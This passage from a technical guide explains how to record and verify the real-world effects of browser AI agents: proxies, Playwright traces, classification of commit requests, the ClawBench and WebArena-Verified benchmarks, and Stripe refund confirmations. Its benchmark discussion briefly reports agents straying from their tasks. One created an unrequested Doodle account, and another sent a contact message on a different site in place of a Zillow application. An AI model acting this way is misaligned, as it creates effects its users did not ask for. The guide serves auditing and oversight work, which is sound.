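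One proxy can record traffic from several programs, which is useful when an agent has a command line as well as a browser, or when a click opens a desktop mail program. Kara and colleagues also used their proxy to record the agents' calls to their language models, to count tokens and measure delays. In a log like theirs, the model's instruction to click "Approve" and the refund request that followed would have timestamps from the same clock.

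Some programs ignore proxy settings. For these, mitmproxy's *Proxy Modes* describes local capture, which intercepts traffic from a whole machine or from one program, chosen by name or process ID. On Linux, local capture needs administrator rights and officially supports kernel version 6.8 or later. It can't capture traffic from a container, a common kind of sandbox, unless the container uses the host machine's network.

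A proxy has no information about which tab, initiator or GUI action produced a request, so requests from two tabs open on the same portal can look identical. The `Referer` and `Origin` headers can still identify the site whose page made a request. Browsers also add `Sec-Fetch-User` when a user action loads a new page, but not when a script sends a request in the background, as happens with the "Approve" button. To connect the refund request to the click, the operator also needs a browser recording or an identifier that the harness adds to each request, which a later section covers.

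### Traffic that a proxy can't read

**Certificate pinning.** Programs that use pinning accept only particular certificates or keys for a site, so they reject the proxy's certificate even if the computer trusts the CA that issued it. Pinning rarely matters for a browser agent, because Chrome does not enforce pins when the certificate comes from a CA that the user or administrator installed, according to Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ*. Firefox does the same by default, as dkg noted in a bug report to Mozilla objecting to this behavior.

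Pinning is more of a problem for desktop and mobile apps. If such an app stops working behind the proxy, the operator can list its servers under mitmproxy's `ignore_hosts` option. The app will then work, but the proxy will not record the contents of its traffic.

HTTP/3 runs over QUIC, which delivers data over UDP, while earlier versions of HTTP use TCP. An ordinary HTTP proxy carries only TCP. When a proxy is set, Chrome uses HTTP/2 instead, as Web Scraper notes, and the proxy can read the traffic as usual. Chromium's *Proxy support in Chrome* describes the same limit for SOCKSv5 proxies, which Chrome uses only for requests over TCP.

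The risk is greater when a firewall redirects the traffic to the proxy than when the browser is configured to use it. The rules that Kara and colleagues published apply only to TCP, so HTTP/3 requests, which use QUIC over UDP, would go straight to the website. mitmproxy can read HTTP/3 in some modes, but in *Mitmproxy 11*, Jain and Hils (2024) report that Chrome does not trust user-added certificate authorities for QUIC. They give three options: supply a publicly trusted certificate, start Chrome with a special switch, or let Chrome fall back to HTTP/2. An operator can't normally get a public certificate for someone else's site, so the fallback is the practical choice.

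Companies that filter staff traffic have the same problem. Cloudflare's *HTTP/3*, a page about the company's filtering service, states that the service can't inspect HTTP/3 traffic from Chrome, Safari or Firefox unless someone disables QUIC. Jain and Hils report that Firefox does accept mitmproxy's CA for QUIC. However, mitmproxy's *Protocols* cautions that the proxy's HTTP/3 support has been tested extensively only with cURL, a command-line tool.

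The most dependable remedy for requests that bypass the proxy is a firewall that lets only the proxy reach the internet. Those requests then fail, and the operator notices a broken page instead of overlooking an unrecorded payment.

**Encrypted site names.** In step 3 of the interception, the browser sent the site's name in readable form. A newer feature, Encrypted Client Hello, hides that name, so when a firewall redirects traffic, the proxy may be unable to determine which site's certificate to imitate. Jain and Hils explain that mitmproxy removes the keys needed to hide the name from the address lookups that pass through it, which forces the browser to send the name openly. mitmproxy does not yet handle encrypted lookups, so the operator should turn those off in the browser.

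**Addresses on the same machine.** By default, Chrome does not use a proxy for requests to "localhost", the computer it runs on. A portal might use such a request to pass a document to a signing program on the computer. According to Chromium's *Proxy support*, adding the rule `<-loopback>` to the list of proxy exceptions sends these requests through the proxy. The rule has no effect if a proxy configuration script chooses the proxy.

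A proxy removes TLS encryption, but a page's script can encrypt data before passing it to the browser. Some card forms protect card numbers this way, and some chat services encrypt every message. If the billing portal did this, the body of the refund request would be unreadable in the proxy log, the HAR file and the CDP events. A DOM snapshot in the trace might still show the $240. The operator could add a script that copies the data just before the page encrypts it, but this changes the page and could break it. If neither method works, the operator has to get the amount from the service.

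### Service workers

According to Playwright's *Network*, Playwright can track any request that a page makes. But some requests come from scripts that do not belong to any open page.

A service worker is a script that a website installs in the browser. W3C's draft standard, *Service Workers Nightly*, places it between the page and the network, where it can answer the page's requests from stored data or send its own requests. It stays installed after the page closes, and the browser starts it when it is needed.

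A CDP recorder attached only to the page can miss a service worker's requests, because the browser treats the worker as a separate target that needs its own connection. To record those requests, the recorder has to open a session for the worker and enable the Network domain there. Alternatively, the command `setBypassServiceWorker` sends the page's requests directly to the network, but the worker can still make requests of its own.

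Playwright has reported service worker requests by default since version 1.57, but only in Chromium. In earlier versions, this was an experimental feature that the operator had to turn on with an environment variable. Another variable, `PLAYWRIGHT_DISABLE_SERVICE_WORKER_NETWORK`, now turns the reporting off, so the operator should check that the harness does not set that variable.

These reports can make one request look like two. In an example in Playwright's *Service Workers*, a page requests a file and the worker fetches it, which produces one event for the page and another for the worker. Only the worker's request could have reached the network. If the billing portal used such a worker, the browser recording could show two refund POSTs for a single approval, while the proxy log would show one.

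The worker's event also has no frame, and trying to get one throws an error. A recorder that looks up the frame of every request could therefore crash on the first request from a worker. It should first call `request.serviceWorker()` to check whether the request came from a worker.

Setting `serviceWorkers` to `'block'` in Playwright avoids all of this by preventing sites from installing service workers. Most sites use workers only to load faster and work normally without them. Blocking them is a sensible default for an agent that handles payments, unless the site depends on a worker for something the agent needs.

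### Requests that outlast the page

A page can send data as the user leaves it by calling `navigator.sendBeacon()`, which gives the browser a small POST request that it can finish sending after the page has gone. A `fetch` request with the `keepalive` option works similarly. Sites use both mainly for analytics, but a document editor could use them to save the last few words a user typed.

Beacons have the type `Ping` in CDP. Closing a tab also ends the recorder's session with it, so the recorder may get the event that announces a beacon request but not the response. The proxy can log both. By default, Playwright closes a page without running its `beforeunload` handlers, which the page can use to save work. An agent that closes a tab may therefore lose a document that would have been saved if a person had closed the tab.

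`fetchLater()`, a newer function in Chromium browsers, lets a page queue a request that the browser sends when the page closes or after a set delay. The page never receives the response. A proxy logs the request like any other when the browser sends it, which may be long after the click that led to it. The Chrome DevTools reference lists no separate type for these requests, so an operator should test whether the browser in use reports them.

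Background sync can delay a request even longer. A page stores the data and registers a sync, and the browser wakes the service worker when the connection returns. If the agent clicks "Approve" while the network is down, the portal could display "Approved" but leave the request in a queue, and the worker might send it after the tab has closed. If the harness closes the browser context before the request is sent, the queue will probably be deleted with the rest of the temporary profile, and the portal will never receive the approval.

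To catch these late requests, the harness should end a run in a fixed order:

1. Load a blank page in the tab, which makes the site's page close while the recorder is still attached.
2. Wait several seconds, or longer if the site uses delayed requests.
3. Close the context so that Playwright can write its files.
4. Close the browser, and stop the proxy last.

### WebSockets and other open connections

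If the portal sends the approval over a WebSocket, CDP and mitmproxy record the message. Playwright's HAR files and traces have included WebSocket traffic only since version 1.61, so a recording from an older version can lack the approval.

dcrousso (2026), in *feat(har): include WebSocket in .har*, added this to Playwright's HAR files. Each connection gets one entry, with the messages in the same `_webSocketMessages` field that Chrome's exports use. The entry is a GET request with status 101, which means that the server agreed to switch to a WebSocket. Anyone who searches the file only for POST requests will therefore miss an approval sent this way. The message times come from the browser in Chromium and WebKit, the engine behind Safari. Firefox does not supply them, so Playwright uses the current time when it handles the message, which may be slightly late.

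Two other kinds of connection, WebTransport and WebRTC, are harder to record. WebTransport is a newer alternative to WebSockets that runs over HTTP/3. CDP reports when a page opens and closes a WebTransport connection, but not the messages in between. WebRTC carries video calls and can carry other data. CDP's Network domain has no events for it, and HTTP proxies can't carry its usual UDP traffic. As webrtcHacks explains, a browser forces WebRTC through a proxy only under the strictest of four privacy modes. Few business sites are likely to send a payment over either kind of connection, so for most agents the operator can block both.

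### New tabs and frames from other sites

Chromium usually runs a frame from another site, such as a card form, in a separate process. CDP treats such a frame as a separate target, as it does a new tab. A recorder connected only to the original page may therefore miss the payment request that the card form sends.

The CDP command `Target.setAutoAttach` automatically opens a session for each new target. It can pause the target until the recorder has enabled the Network domain, so that the recorder doesn't miss the first request. The recorder must send the command again in each new session, because a card form can contain further frames.

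Playwright makes these connections itself, and a HAR file or trace that covers the whole browser context includes every tab in it. The usual mistake is to listen for requests on only one page. A script that starts listening to a new tab when Playwright reports it also misses that tab's first request. Listening on the context avoids both problems.

### Coverage by route

The table gives one column to Playwright's HAR files and traces because both rely on the same browser events. It assumes a Chromium browser and a recording that covers the whole context. "Probably" marks answers that follow from how the feature works but that the documentation does not confirm.

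| Route | CDP | Playwright HAR and trace | Proxy | How to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service worker request | Only with a session for the worker | Probably, since version 1.57 | Yes | Attach to the worker, or block service workers |
| Beacon or keepalive request as a tab closes | Probably the request; perhaps not the response | Same as CDP | Yes | Load a blank page and wait before closing |
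| Deferred request (`fetchLater`) | Test needed | Test needed | Yes, once sent | Keep the browser and proxy running |
| Background sync | Only with a session for the worker | Probably, while the context is open | Yes, once sent | Block service workers, or keep the context open |
| WebSocket message | Yes | Since version 1.61 | Yes | Update Playwright |
| WebTransport message | Opening and closing only | Probably not | Not through an ordinary HTTP proxy | Allow only the proxy to reach the internet |
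| WebRTC data | No | Probably not | Not by default | Block WebRTC |
| New tab | Only with a session for the tab | Yes | Yes, but does not identify the tab | Use `Target.setAutoAttach` |
| Frame from another site | Only with a session for the frame | Yes | Yes, but does not identify the frame | Use `Target.setAutoAttach` |
| Request to localhost | Yes | Yes | Not by default in Chrome | Add `<-loopback>` |
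| Data that the page encrypts | Encrypted form only | Encrypted form; a snapshot may show the original | Encrypted form only | Keep DOM snapshots and ask the service |
| Request from another program | No | No | Yes, if its traffic passes through | Use local capture |

For an agent that handles payments on ordinary business sites, a reasonable setup is a current version of Playwright with service workers blocked, a trace and HAR file covering the whole browser context, and a proxy that all internet traffic must pass through. For an agent that only reads pages, the proxy is probably not worth the extra work and the risk of storing passwords and cookies.

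### Effects that start on the server

Even a complete record of the agent's traffic omits anything the service does without a further request from the agent's machine. For example, the portal's messages to the payment company and the mail service do not pass through the browser or the proxy.

Some of these effects begin long after the session. If the agent ticks a box labeled "Automatically approve refunds under $300", the recorders capture one request that changes a setting. The portal may then pay dozens of refunds over the following months, with no click or browser request for any of them. Subscriptions, scheduled transfers and email forwarding rules work the same way.

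Leaving the recorders running would not capture these later steps, because the agent's machine takes no part in them. An operator who also runs the portal could record the outgoing traffic from the portal's server. If someone else runs the service, the evidence has to come from that service or from whoever received the money or the message.

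## Separating requests that change something from the rest

An ordinary session can produce hundreds of requests, but only a few change anything. For the $240 refund, the operator has to find the commit request, the POST to `/refunds/approve`, among page loads, analytics and polling. The HTTP method is not a reliable way to pick out the requests that change something, because keeping only POST, PUT, DELETE and PATCH (which changes part of what is at an address) would include many requests that only read data and miss some that change it.

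### Why the method is not enough

Many sites use GraphQL, a language for requesting data or changes to it. A query reads data, and a mutation changes it. The page usually sends both by POST to a single address, such as `/graphql`, so the requests to view the refund and to approve it can have the same method and URL and differ only in the body. Some sites shorten the body with persisted queries, where the page sends an identifier and the server looks up the matching operation. The log may then contain only a name and a random-looking identifier.

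One request can also hold several operations. When the agent clicks "Approve", a page might send this:

```json
[
  {"operationName": "RefundDetails",
   "query": "query RefundDetails { refund(id: 1) { status } }"},
  {"operationName": "ApproveRefund",
   "query": "mutation ApproveRefund { approveRefund(id: 1) { status } }"},
  {"operationName": "EmailCustomer",
   "query": "mutation EmailCustomer { sendReceipt(refundId: 1) { sent } }"}
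]
```

If a single GraphQL POST contains one read and two changes, such as a refund and an email, a log with one row per request lists only the POST. GraphQL servers often return status 200 even when an operation fails and put the error in the response body, so the refund could succeed and the email fail under the same 200. The recorder should split a batch into one row per operation and store each operation's part of the response in its row.

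Filtering requests by HTTP method also misses changes that some sites make in response to GET. Links that confirm an email address or cancel a subscription often work this way. An agent that opens a confirmation link from its inbox can activate an account without sending a POST.

### How ClawBench recognizes a commit request

For *ClawBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had to identify commit requests on websites they did not control. The benchmark's 153 everyday tasks, such as ordering food, booking appointments and applying for jobs, run on 144 live sites. An agent's mistake could place a real order, so the test system tries to block the commit request before it reaches the site.

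A person first did each task in the same recording setup and identified the request that would commit the result. The researchers turned that request into a rule with a URL pattern, a method and any required body fields. During an agent's run, a program connected through CDP compared each outgoing request with the rule. It saved and blocked any request that matched and let all other traffic through. According to the project's documentation (NAIL Group, *ClawBench*, 2026), the program then stops the agent and ends the recording.

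On some sites, the rule depends on the request body. In the project's task definitions, sending an email and setting up a vacation reply both make a POST request to the same webmail address, and only the `_action` field distinguishes them.

Zhang and colleagues ran eight models on every task, for a total of 1,224 runs. They recorded video, screenshots, network traffic, browser events and the agent's messages. A language model then compared each run with the human recording and passed or failed it. Its verdicts matched those of human reviewers in 93.5% of runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 85.0% of runs by GPT-5.4.

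| Model | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% |

Companies have since released stronger models, so these scores are out of date. The traffic is still informative because much of it depends on the websites.

In the human runs, the program blocked every annotated commit request that the person reached and didn't block any page loads. The agents triggered a rule in only 111 runs, across 35 tasks. But the success rates add up to about 215 passed runs, so at least 104 of those contained no matching request. This is partly because the judge could pass a run that stopped at an allowed point, such as a phone check, and partly because some tasks have no working rule. For tasks behind a payment wall, where the agent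 has no valid card, NAIL Group uses a placeholder pattern that never matches. A log without a match therefore doesn't prove that the agent never tried to place an order.

A match also doesn't prove that the agent did what the user asked. In a later set of 130 tasks, a run passes only if a request matches the rule and a language model judges that the request's body fulfills the instruction. NAIL Group reports that 48.5% of GLM-5.1's runs produced a match but only 18.5% passed, so about six in ten runs with a match failed the second check. Some of the requests in those runs may have been orders for the wrong item, which a record of side effects still has to include.

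### The 177,687 requests that the rules let through

Zhang and colleagues also sorted 177,687 POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests that were not the annotated commit requests:

| Category | Share | Approximate number | Average per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party tracking and advertising | 57.1% | 101,500 | 83 |
| Challenges from content delivery networks, and GraphQL reads | 41.5% | 73,700 | 60 |
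| Login | 0.7% | 1,240 | 1.0 |
| Shopping cart and session state | 0.2% | 360 | 0.3 |
| Form validation | 0.2% | 360 | 0.3 |
| Wording such as "submit", "checkout" or "payment" | 0.26% | 464 | 0.4 |

The last column assumes that all the requests came from the 1,224 agent runs, which gives 145 requests per run and one with commit-like wording every 2.6 runs. Zhang and colleagues do not state which runs the count covers. If the count also includes the 153 human runs, the averages fall to 129 requests per run and one with commit-like wording every three runs. The count is unlikely to cover only the human runs, because they would have to average 1,161 write-type requests each, and the median human run made 777 requests of all kinds.

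Both averages probably understate the traffic of a working agent, because the median GPT-5.4 run made no requests and such runs pull the averages down.

The researchers inspected the 464 requests with commit-like wording by hand. They found preliminary checkout data, the start-up traffic of card forms, and price previews, and concluded that none had an irreversible effect. This is good evidence that a filter by method would make the refund hard to find among irrelevant requests. It is weaker evidence that the rules missed nothing, because a change sent to an address like `/sync` or `/save` contains none of the commit-like words. If one in a thousand of the 73,700 challenges and reads was actually a mutation, the audit missed about 74 changes. The audit also left out GET requests.

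"Irreversible" is also too narrow a test for this reference. In a run on Doodle, a scheduling site, Qwen 3.5 created an account before the program blocked the request for the poll. A new account is a side effect even if the user can delete it later. In another run, the agent replaced a rental application on Zillow with a contact message on a different site, viewit.ca, which a rule written for Zillow can't match.

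The choice of tasks also makes the result look cleaner. Zhang and colleagues excluded tasks with several irreversible steps and tasks with uncontrolled changes to account settings, but an agent in a billing portal may do both in one session.

### Two misleading checkouts

Two of ClawBench's recorded cases, both involving Claude Sonnet 4.6, show what can go wrong when a log contains something that looks like a purchase.

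On DoorDash, a food delivery site, the agent was asked to order a Big Mac and 20 McNuggets with the fastest delivery. It filled the cart, concluded that "Both items are correct" and continued to the checkout page. The browser then sent a `dropoffOptions` request without the required `cartId` field. According to Zhang and colleagues, no order went through as a result. The agent's statement was only about the cart, so it would have been poor evidence of a purchase. The request's name also suggests that it concerned delivery options, so even a complete request might not have placed the order. An operator who logged only the URL and method could have wrongly recorded a purchase.

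At Soko Glam, a cosmetics shop, the agent put a $21 cleanser and a $25 serum in the bag and started filling in the checkout form. While it was still typing the street address, the page sent a "Proposal" request to Shopify, the company behind the checkout software. The address, city and phone fields were empty, but the request matched the rule for the purchase. The agent never clicked the button to submit the form, and the judge failed the run.

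Zhang and colleagues say the agent in the Soko Glam run stopped short of the last step. The project's documentation suggests that the premature match may have ended the run partway through the address, because the program stops the agent when a request matches. A loose rule is likely to interrupt legitimate work if the operator uses rules to block requests, and it adds a false purchase to the record if the rules only label them. A rule that required the address fields to contain text would not have matched the preliminary request.

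### WebArena-Verified's rules for HAR events

WebArena is a benchmark that runs its own copies of websites, so the test sites don't change unless the researchers change them. *WebArena Verified* audited WebArena's 812 tasks and repaired faulty checks. The revised benchmark wrongly failed about 11% fewer runs of the one agent tested, although this figure covers all the repairs.

*Network Event-Based Evaluation*, published by the software company ServiceNow, explains how the new version of the WebArena benchmark checks network events from a HAR file. The original version checked some tasks by looking for elements on a page, which fails when the layout changes. The new version sorts network events into navigation, modification and other, using the HTTP method and two headers. A request with both `Sec-Fetch-Dest: document` and `Sec-Fetch-Mode: navigate` loads a page. Among these requests, GET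 counts as navigation, and POST, PUT, DELETE and PATCH count as modification.

ServiceNow's description doesn't settle whether a background request without those headers can also count as a modification. The refund request is one of these, because a script sends it without loading a new page. A rule for the refund can avoid the problem by leaving out the event type:

```json
{
  "evaluator": "NetworkEventEvaluator",
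  "url_match_mode": "exact",
  "last_event_only": false,
  "expected": {
    "url": "https://billing.example.com/refunds/approve",
    "http_method": "POST",
    "post_data": {
      "customer": "Example Ltd",
      "amount": "240",
      "currency": "USD"
    },
    "response_status": 204
  }
}
```

According to ServiceNow's *NetworkEventEvaluator*, the reference page for these rules, the evaluator first finds events whose URL and headers match. It then checks the method, status and data of the last one, or accepts any of them if `last_event_only` is false. The defaults are method GET and status 200, so a rule that relied on them would reject the portal's POST with status 204. The amount is in quotation marks because `post_data` takes text values. ServiceNow describes this check for form data, so an operator should test it on a JSON body like the portal's before relying on it.

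Rules can also ignore parts of a URL that change every time, such as a session identifier or a timestamp. They can require a particular `Referer` header, for example to accept a checkout only if the agent came from the cart page.

These rules check whether the agent made a request the benchmark expected. Neither setting of `last_event_only` counts the matches, so a click that approved the refund twice would still pass. The rules can also miss unexpected changes, which is a bigger gap. ServiceNow's *Evaluation* notes that tasks that only retrieve information may have no network rule. An agent that looked up an order and cancelled it by mistake could pass such a task if its answer was right. An operator can use the same format but has to save every match and examine the requests that match no rule.

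ServiceNow also says network rules can't check the page's appearance and text, the state of its scripts, content that loads after the page first appears, or the user's experience. The operator has to convert the HAR file to the evaluator's event format before running the evaluation.

ServiceNow's *v1.0.0* compares the two versions and presents network rules as a replacement for the old method of checking pages for stored changes. But a matching request doesn't prove that the server stored the change, as the next section discusses.

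### Sites that declare their own changes

A company that builds its own portal can avoid much of this guesswork by declaring which controls change stored data. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, did this for 500 artificial websites on which agents can practice. They are a different group from the ClawBench researchers. Each control that can change the database has a state-change marker with five parts:

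*m* = (*e*, *pre*, *R*, *W*, *Ω*)

*e* is the button or other element, *pre* is the condition that must hold beforehand, *R* and *W* are the database fields the operation may read and write, and *Ω* describes the operation and its arguments. For the refund, *e* would be the "Approve" button and *pre* would require a pending refund. *R* would include the amount, *W* would include the status, and *Ω* would name the operation `ApproveRefund`.

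Scrolling, opening menus and typing in a field have no marker, so they can't write to the database. In 1,800 successful practice runs, only a small share of steps triggered a marker. When one does, a language model proposes the change to the database. The simulator accepts it only if the condition holds, the change stays within the permitted fields, and the result follows the site's rules. With this check, updates violated those rules 2.8% of the time, compared with 14.3% without it.

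Those percentages come from a simulator in which a model writes the updates, so they don't predict errors in an ordinary billing portal. But developers can use the same kind of declaration in real software. If the portal included the marker's operation name in each request, the recorder could identify the approval without interpreting the URL.

### A procedure for sorting requests

Most operators work with sites that declare nothing. They can sort the traffic as follows:

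1. Split each batch into separate operations, and treat each outgoing WebSocket message as an operation too.
2. Set aside requests to known trackers.
3. Compare the rest with rules for each site that cover the URL, method and body.
4. For GraphQL, check the operation's name and whether it is a query or a mutation.
5. Send whatever remains to a person for review.

In code, steps 2 to 5 might look like this:

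```python
def classify(op):
    if (op.host, op.path) in KNOWN_TRACKERS:
        return "background"

    field_missing = False
    for rule in RULES.get(op.host, []):
        if (op.method, op.name) != (rule.method, rule.operation):
            continue
        if not re.fullmatch(rule.path, op.path):
            continue
        if all(op.body.get(f) not in (None, "") for f in rule.required):
            return rule.label          # "commit", "preliminary" or "read"
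        field_missing = True

    if field_missing:
        return "review: field missing"
    if op.kind == "mutation":
        return "review: unknown change"
    if op.kind == "query":
        return "read"
    if op.method in {"GET", "HEAD", "QUERY"} and not ACTION_WORDS.search(op.url):
        return "read"
    return "review: no rule"
```

`op` is one operation, and `op.name` is its GraphQL name. For requests that don't use GraphQL, both `op.name` and the matching rule's `rule.operation` are empty. If a required field is empty, the code sends the request to review. This check would have caught both misleading checkouts if the rules had listed the right fields.

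The filter lists that ad blockers use are a reasonable starting point for identifying requests to trackers. The code compares the path as well as the host, because one company's servers may receive both analytics and customer messages. It labels the requests that match, and the operator should keep the original traffic, since a mistake in the list would otherwise destroy the evidence of a real change.

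**Site rules.** Someone can write a rule by recording the action in a test account, then recording it again but stopping just before the last click. Requests that appear only in the first recording are candidates for the commit request. The second recording shows preliminary requests, like the one at Soko Glam, which can have their own rules.

A rule that identifies the refund request should require an amount but accept any value, not just $240. If the agent approves $2,400 by mistake, the operator needs the record to include that refund. Checking the amount against the user's instruction is a separate step.

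A developer can give a GraphQL operation any name, so the keyword "query" or "mutation" in its text is better evidence of whether it changes something than a name like `ApproveRefund`. A request that uses a persisted query may not include this text, but the operator can sometimes find it in the page's scripts or in an earlier request that registered it. If the operator can't find it, the operation should go to review unless a site rule covers it.

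The code flags a GET request only if its URL contains a word such as "delete", "confirm" or "unsubscribe", because sending every image and stylesheet to review would be impractical. It will miss links whose URLs have a random code instead of such a word, including many confirmation links. If the agent reads email, the operator should also flag every link the agent opens from a message.

ClawBench's figures suggest that the review workload is manageable, since about two write-type requests per run remain if rules correctly remove the trackers, challenges and reads. The reviewer needs each request's body, its response and the actions just before it. If the purpose is still unclear, the reviewer can repeat the action in a test account and see what changes. Each decision should become a new rule, so that nobody has to review the same request twice.

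An operator with little time should begin with rules for payments, deletions and outgoing messages. Until rules cover the other requests, the record should label those requests "unknown" rather than "no effect", because no one has checked whether they change anything.

### How rules go stale

A website's owner can change the site's requests without notice. A new release might move the approval from `/refunds/approve` to `/v2/refunds`, rename an operation or assign new identifiers to persisted queries. The ClawBench paper by Zhang and colleagues notes that live sites also vary by region and account, and run A/B tests, which show different versions to different visitors. A rule can therefore work in the test account and fail in the agent's account on the same day.

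An outdated rule produces no error message. The approval goes through, but no rule matches its request, so the report lists no commit request, just as it would if the agent had never clicked. The procedure above reduces this risk by sending unfamiliar POST requests to review, but a change could still be missing from the report if the site starts sending it by GET or to a host on the tracker list.

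A looser rule keeps working for longer as a site changes, but it can also match requests that change nothing. A pattern that accepts any version number in a URL is usually safe, but one that accepts any URL containing "refund" would also match a request that only previews the amount.

Each rule should include the date when someone last confirmed it. For important actions, the operator can make a small real transaction in a test account every week and check that the rule matches exactly once. A rule may also be out of date if unrecognized requests from one site suddenly increase, or if no commit request follows a click on "Approve".

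When a rule turns out to be wrong, the operator should also apply the corrected version to earlier runs. ServiceNow lists this as an advantage of checking network traces, since the evaluator can reprocess old recordings without opening a browser. The operator needs the original traffic for this, and should store the rule version with each result so that a later reader can see why the same request has two different labels.

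## Getting the service to confirm what happened

After finding the commit request, the operator needs to learn what the service did with it. This requires a confirmation, meaning a statement by the service that it accepted or completed a change. In the refund case, the browser sent a POST for $240 and the portal replied with status 204. That supports the first two claims, that the browser sent the request and that the service accepted it. The operator needs a stronger confirmation to show that the service also stored the refund.

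The table lists six kinds of confirmation, roughly from weakest to strongest as evidence that the service stored the refund:

| Confirmation | What it shows | Main gap | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status code | The server accepted or refused the request | The work may be unfinished, or the body may contain an error | Anyone with a browser or proxy recording |
| Response body with a refund number | The service created a record of the refund | The refund may fail later | Anyone with a recording that includes bodies |
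| Confirmation email | The service got far enough to send a message | It may only acknowledge the request | Whoever can read the mailbox |
| Webhook, a message that the service sends later | The service logged an event for this refund | It can be late, repeated or missing | An account administrator with a public server |
| Read-back, a fresh query after the action | The service has the refund on record now | The answer may come from an old copy | Anyone with a login or API access |
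| Database query | The stored data itself | It doesn't cover the bank or the mail service | The company that runs the service |

An API (application programming interface) lets programs use a service without going through its web pages. Many operators have no API access to the sites their agents use. Their only evidence of what happened is usually the status code, the response body, an email, and what they can read back through the site's own pages.

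### Success codes with errors in the body

A status code describes one server's response. The portal's server may contact a payment company before or after it replies with 204, and the browser receives the same code either way.

A success code can also accompany an error, as with the GraphQL batch in the previous section. GraphQL's *Serving over HTTP* gives the reason: HTTP has no code for partial success, so a server should return a code in the 200s whenever the response contains some data. The portal's reply to a click on "Approve" might then have this body:

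```json
{
  "data": {
    "approveRefund": {"status": "APPROVED"},
    "sendReceipt": null
  },
  "errors": [
    {"message": "Mail service unavailable", "path": ["sendReceipt"]}
  ]
}
```

If a GraphQL request fails before the operation starts, the response must contain `errors` and omit `data`, so the operator can record that nothing changed. If `data` is present but null, the operation started and may have changed something before it failed.

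According to Salesforce's *Status Codes and Error Responses*, the company's GraphQL service can return a 200 status for a request that names a nonexistent object, and it returns 200 for an invalid record ID. A recorder should therefore check the response body for errors before it labels a request as accepted.

### Work that the server has only accepted

After a 202 response, the operator still has to find out whether the server did the work. According to the HTTP standard, as reproduced in *2××*, the response ought to point to a status monitor, an address where the client can follow the job. The example in *202 Accepted* gives the address `/batch-status/5545` in a `Link` header.

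If the portal worked this way, the page's script would probably query the monitor every few seconds. The HAR file would then include the final answer if the harness left the tab open long enough. Otherwise, the harness can query the monitor's address directly, using the session's cookies. Until the monitor returns an outcome, the record should list the refund as "accepted, not complete".

Deletions can raise the same problem. An older edition of the standard, quoted in RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2015), recommended one of three codes for a successful DELETE: 202 if the server would probably delete the item but had not yet done so, 204 if it had deleted the item and had nothing to add, and 200 if it had deleted the item and was describing the result. A site can depart from these recommendations and return 200 while the deletion is still in a queue.

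### Lost responses and server errors

*Advanced error handling*, a guide from the payment company Stripe, points out that restoring a lost connection does not show whether the refund went through. Stripe also treats status 500 as indeterminate, because the operation may have had side effects before the error occurred.

Status codes in the 400s are usually clearer. At Stripe, a request fails before any work begins if it has invalid parameters, uses an invalid key or exceeds the rate limit. Status 409 needs more care because it can mean that an earlier copy of the same request is still running. The server has refused the second copy, but the first may still succeed.

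### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is a unique value that a client attaches to a request so that the server can recognize a repeat. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes how this works in version 1 of its API:

1. The client generates a key, usually a long random string, and sends it in the `Idempotency-Key` header.
2. The server starts the operation and saves the resulting status code and body under that key.
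3. If the client sends the request again with the same key, the server returns the saved response without repeating the operation.
4. If the repeat has the same key but different parameters, such as a new amount, the server returns an error.

Stripe marks a saved response with the header `Idempotent-Replayed: true`, which helps an investigator who finds two requests for the same refund in a log. The requests should have produced only one refund if they used the same idempotency key, but may have produced two if their keys differed.

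The portal's developers, not the agent, decide whether a second click on "Approve" reuses the first key or gets a new one. Stripe suggests deriving the key from an existing object, such as a shopping cart's identifier, to prevent double submissions. A second click would be harmless if the portal derived the key from the customer's refund request, but the customer could receive $480 if the portal generated a random key for each click. Stripe rejects refunds that total more than the original charge, but that would not block the second refund if the customer had originally paid $600.

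The operator can look for the key among the request headers in the HAR file. If the portal's server adds the key when it contacts the payment company, the browser has no record of it. The harness can't fix this by adding a key of its own, because a server that doesn't support the header will ignore it.

Keys also expire. Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours in version 1 and may then delete them, after which a repeat with the old key can start a second refund. Stripe advises retrying only within the first 24 hours, and after that finding out what happened by retrieving the object, inspecting the request in Stripe's web dashboard, and checking the webhooks. If these don't settle it, the company should contact Stripe before repeating the operation. Version 2 uses a 30-day window.

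The saved response can also be misleading. If the first attempt returned a 500 error, every retry with the same idempotency key returns that error, even if Stripe completed the refund while recovering from the fault. Repeated errors are therefore no stronger evidence that the refund failed than the first one. Version 2 of Stripe's API instead tries to finish the failed work and returns an updated response.

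### The states of a refund

Suppose that the portal pays its refunds through Stripe. According to Stripe's *Create a refund*, the portal's server receives a refund object if the call succeeds and an error if it doesn't. Shortened, the object might look like this:

```json
{
  "id": "re_1234",
  "object": "refund",
  "amount": 24000,
  "currency": "usd",
  "payment_intent": "pi_5678",
  "receipt_number": null,
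  "status": "pending"
}
```

The amount is in cents, and `payment_intent` identifies the original payment. The object shows that Stripe has created the refund, but not that the customer has the money. Docs.rs' *async-stripe-shared 1.0.0-rc.6*, the documentation for an independent code library, lists five values for `status`. Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* explains how a refund moves between them:

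| Status | Meaning | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| `requires_action` | Stripe has emailed the customer to ask for bank details | `pending`, `failed` or `canceled` |
| `pending` | The refund is waiting or in progress | `succeeded` or `failed` |
| `succeeded` | Stripe expects the money to reach the customer's bank | `requires_action` or `failed`, if the bank returns the money |
| `failed` | The customer will not receive this refund | The company has to repay the customer another way |
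| `canceled` | Someone cancelled the refund before it reached the customer | Nothing further |

Only some payment methods, such as bank transfers, use `requires_action`. For card payments, a refund can stay pending because the company's Stripe balance is too low. According to Stripe's *Understanding refund statuses*, the dashboard shows the reason when a user hovers over "Refund pending". The company has to add money if the reason is "insufficient funds", but only has to wait if it is "bank processing".

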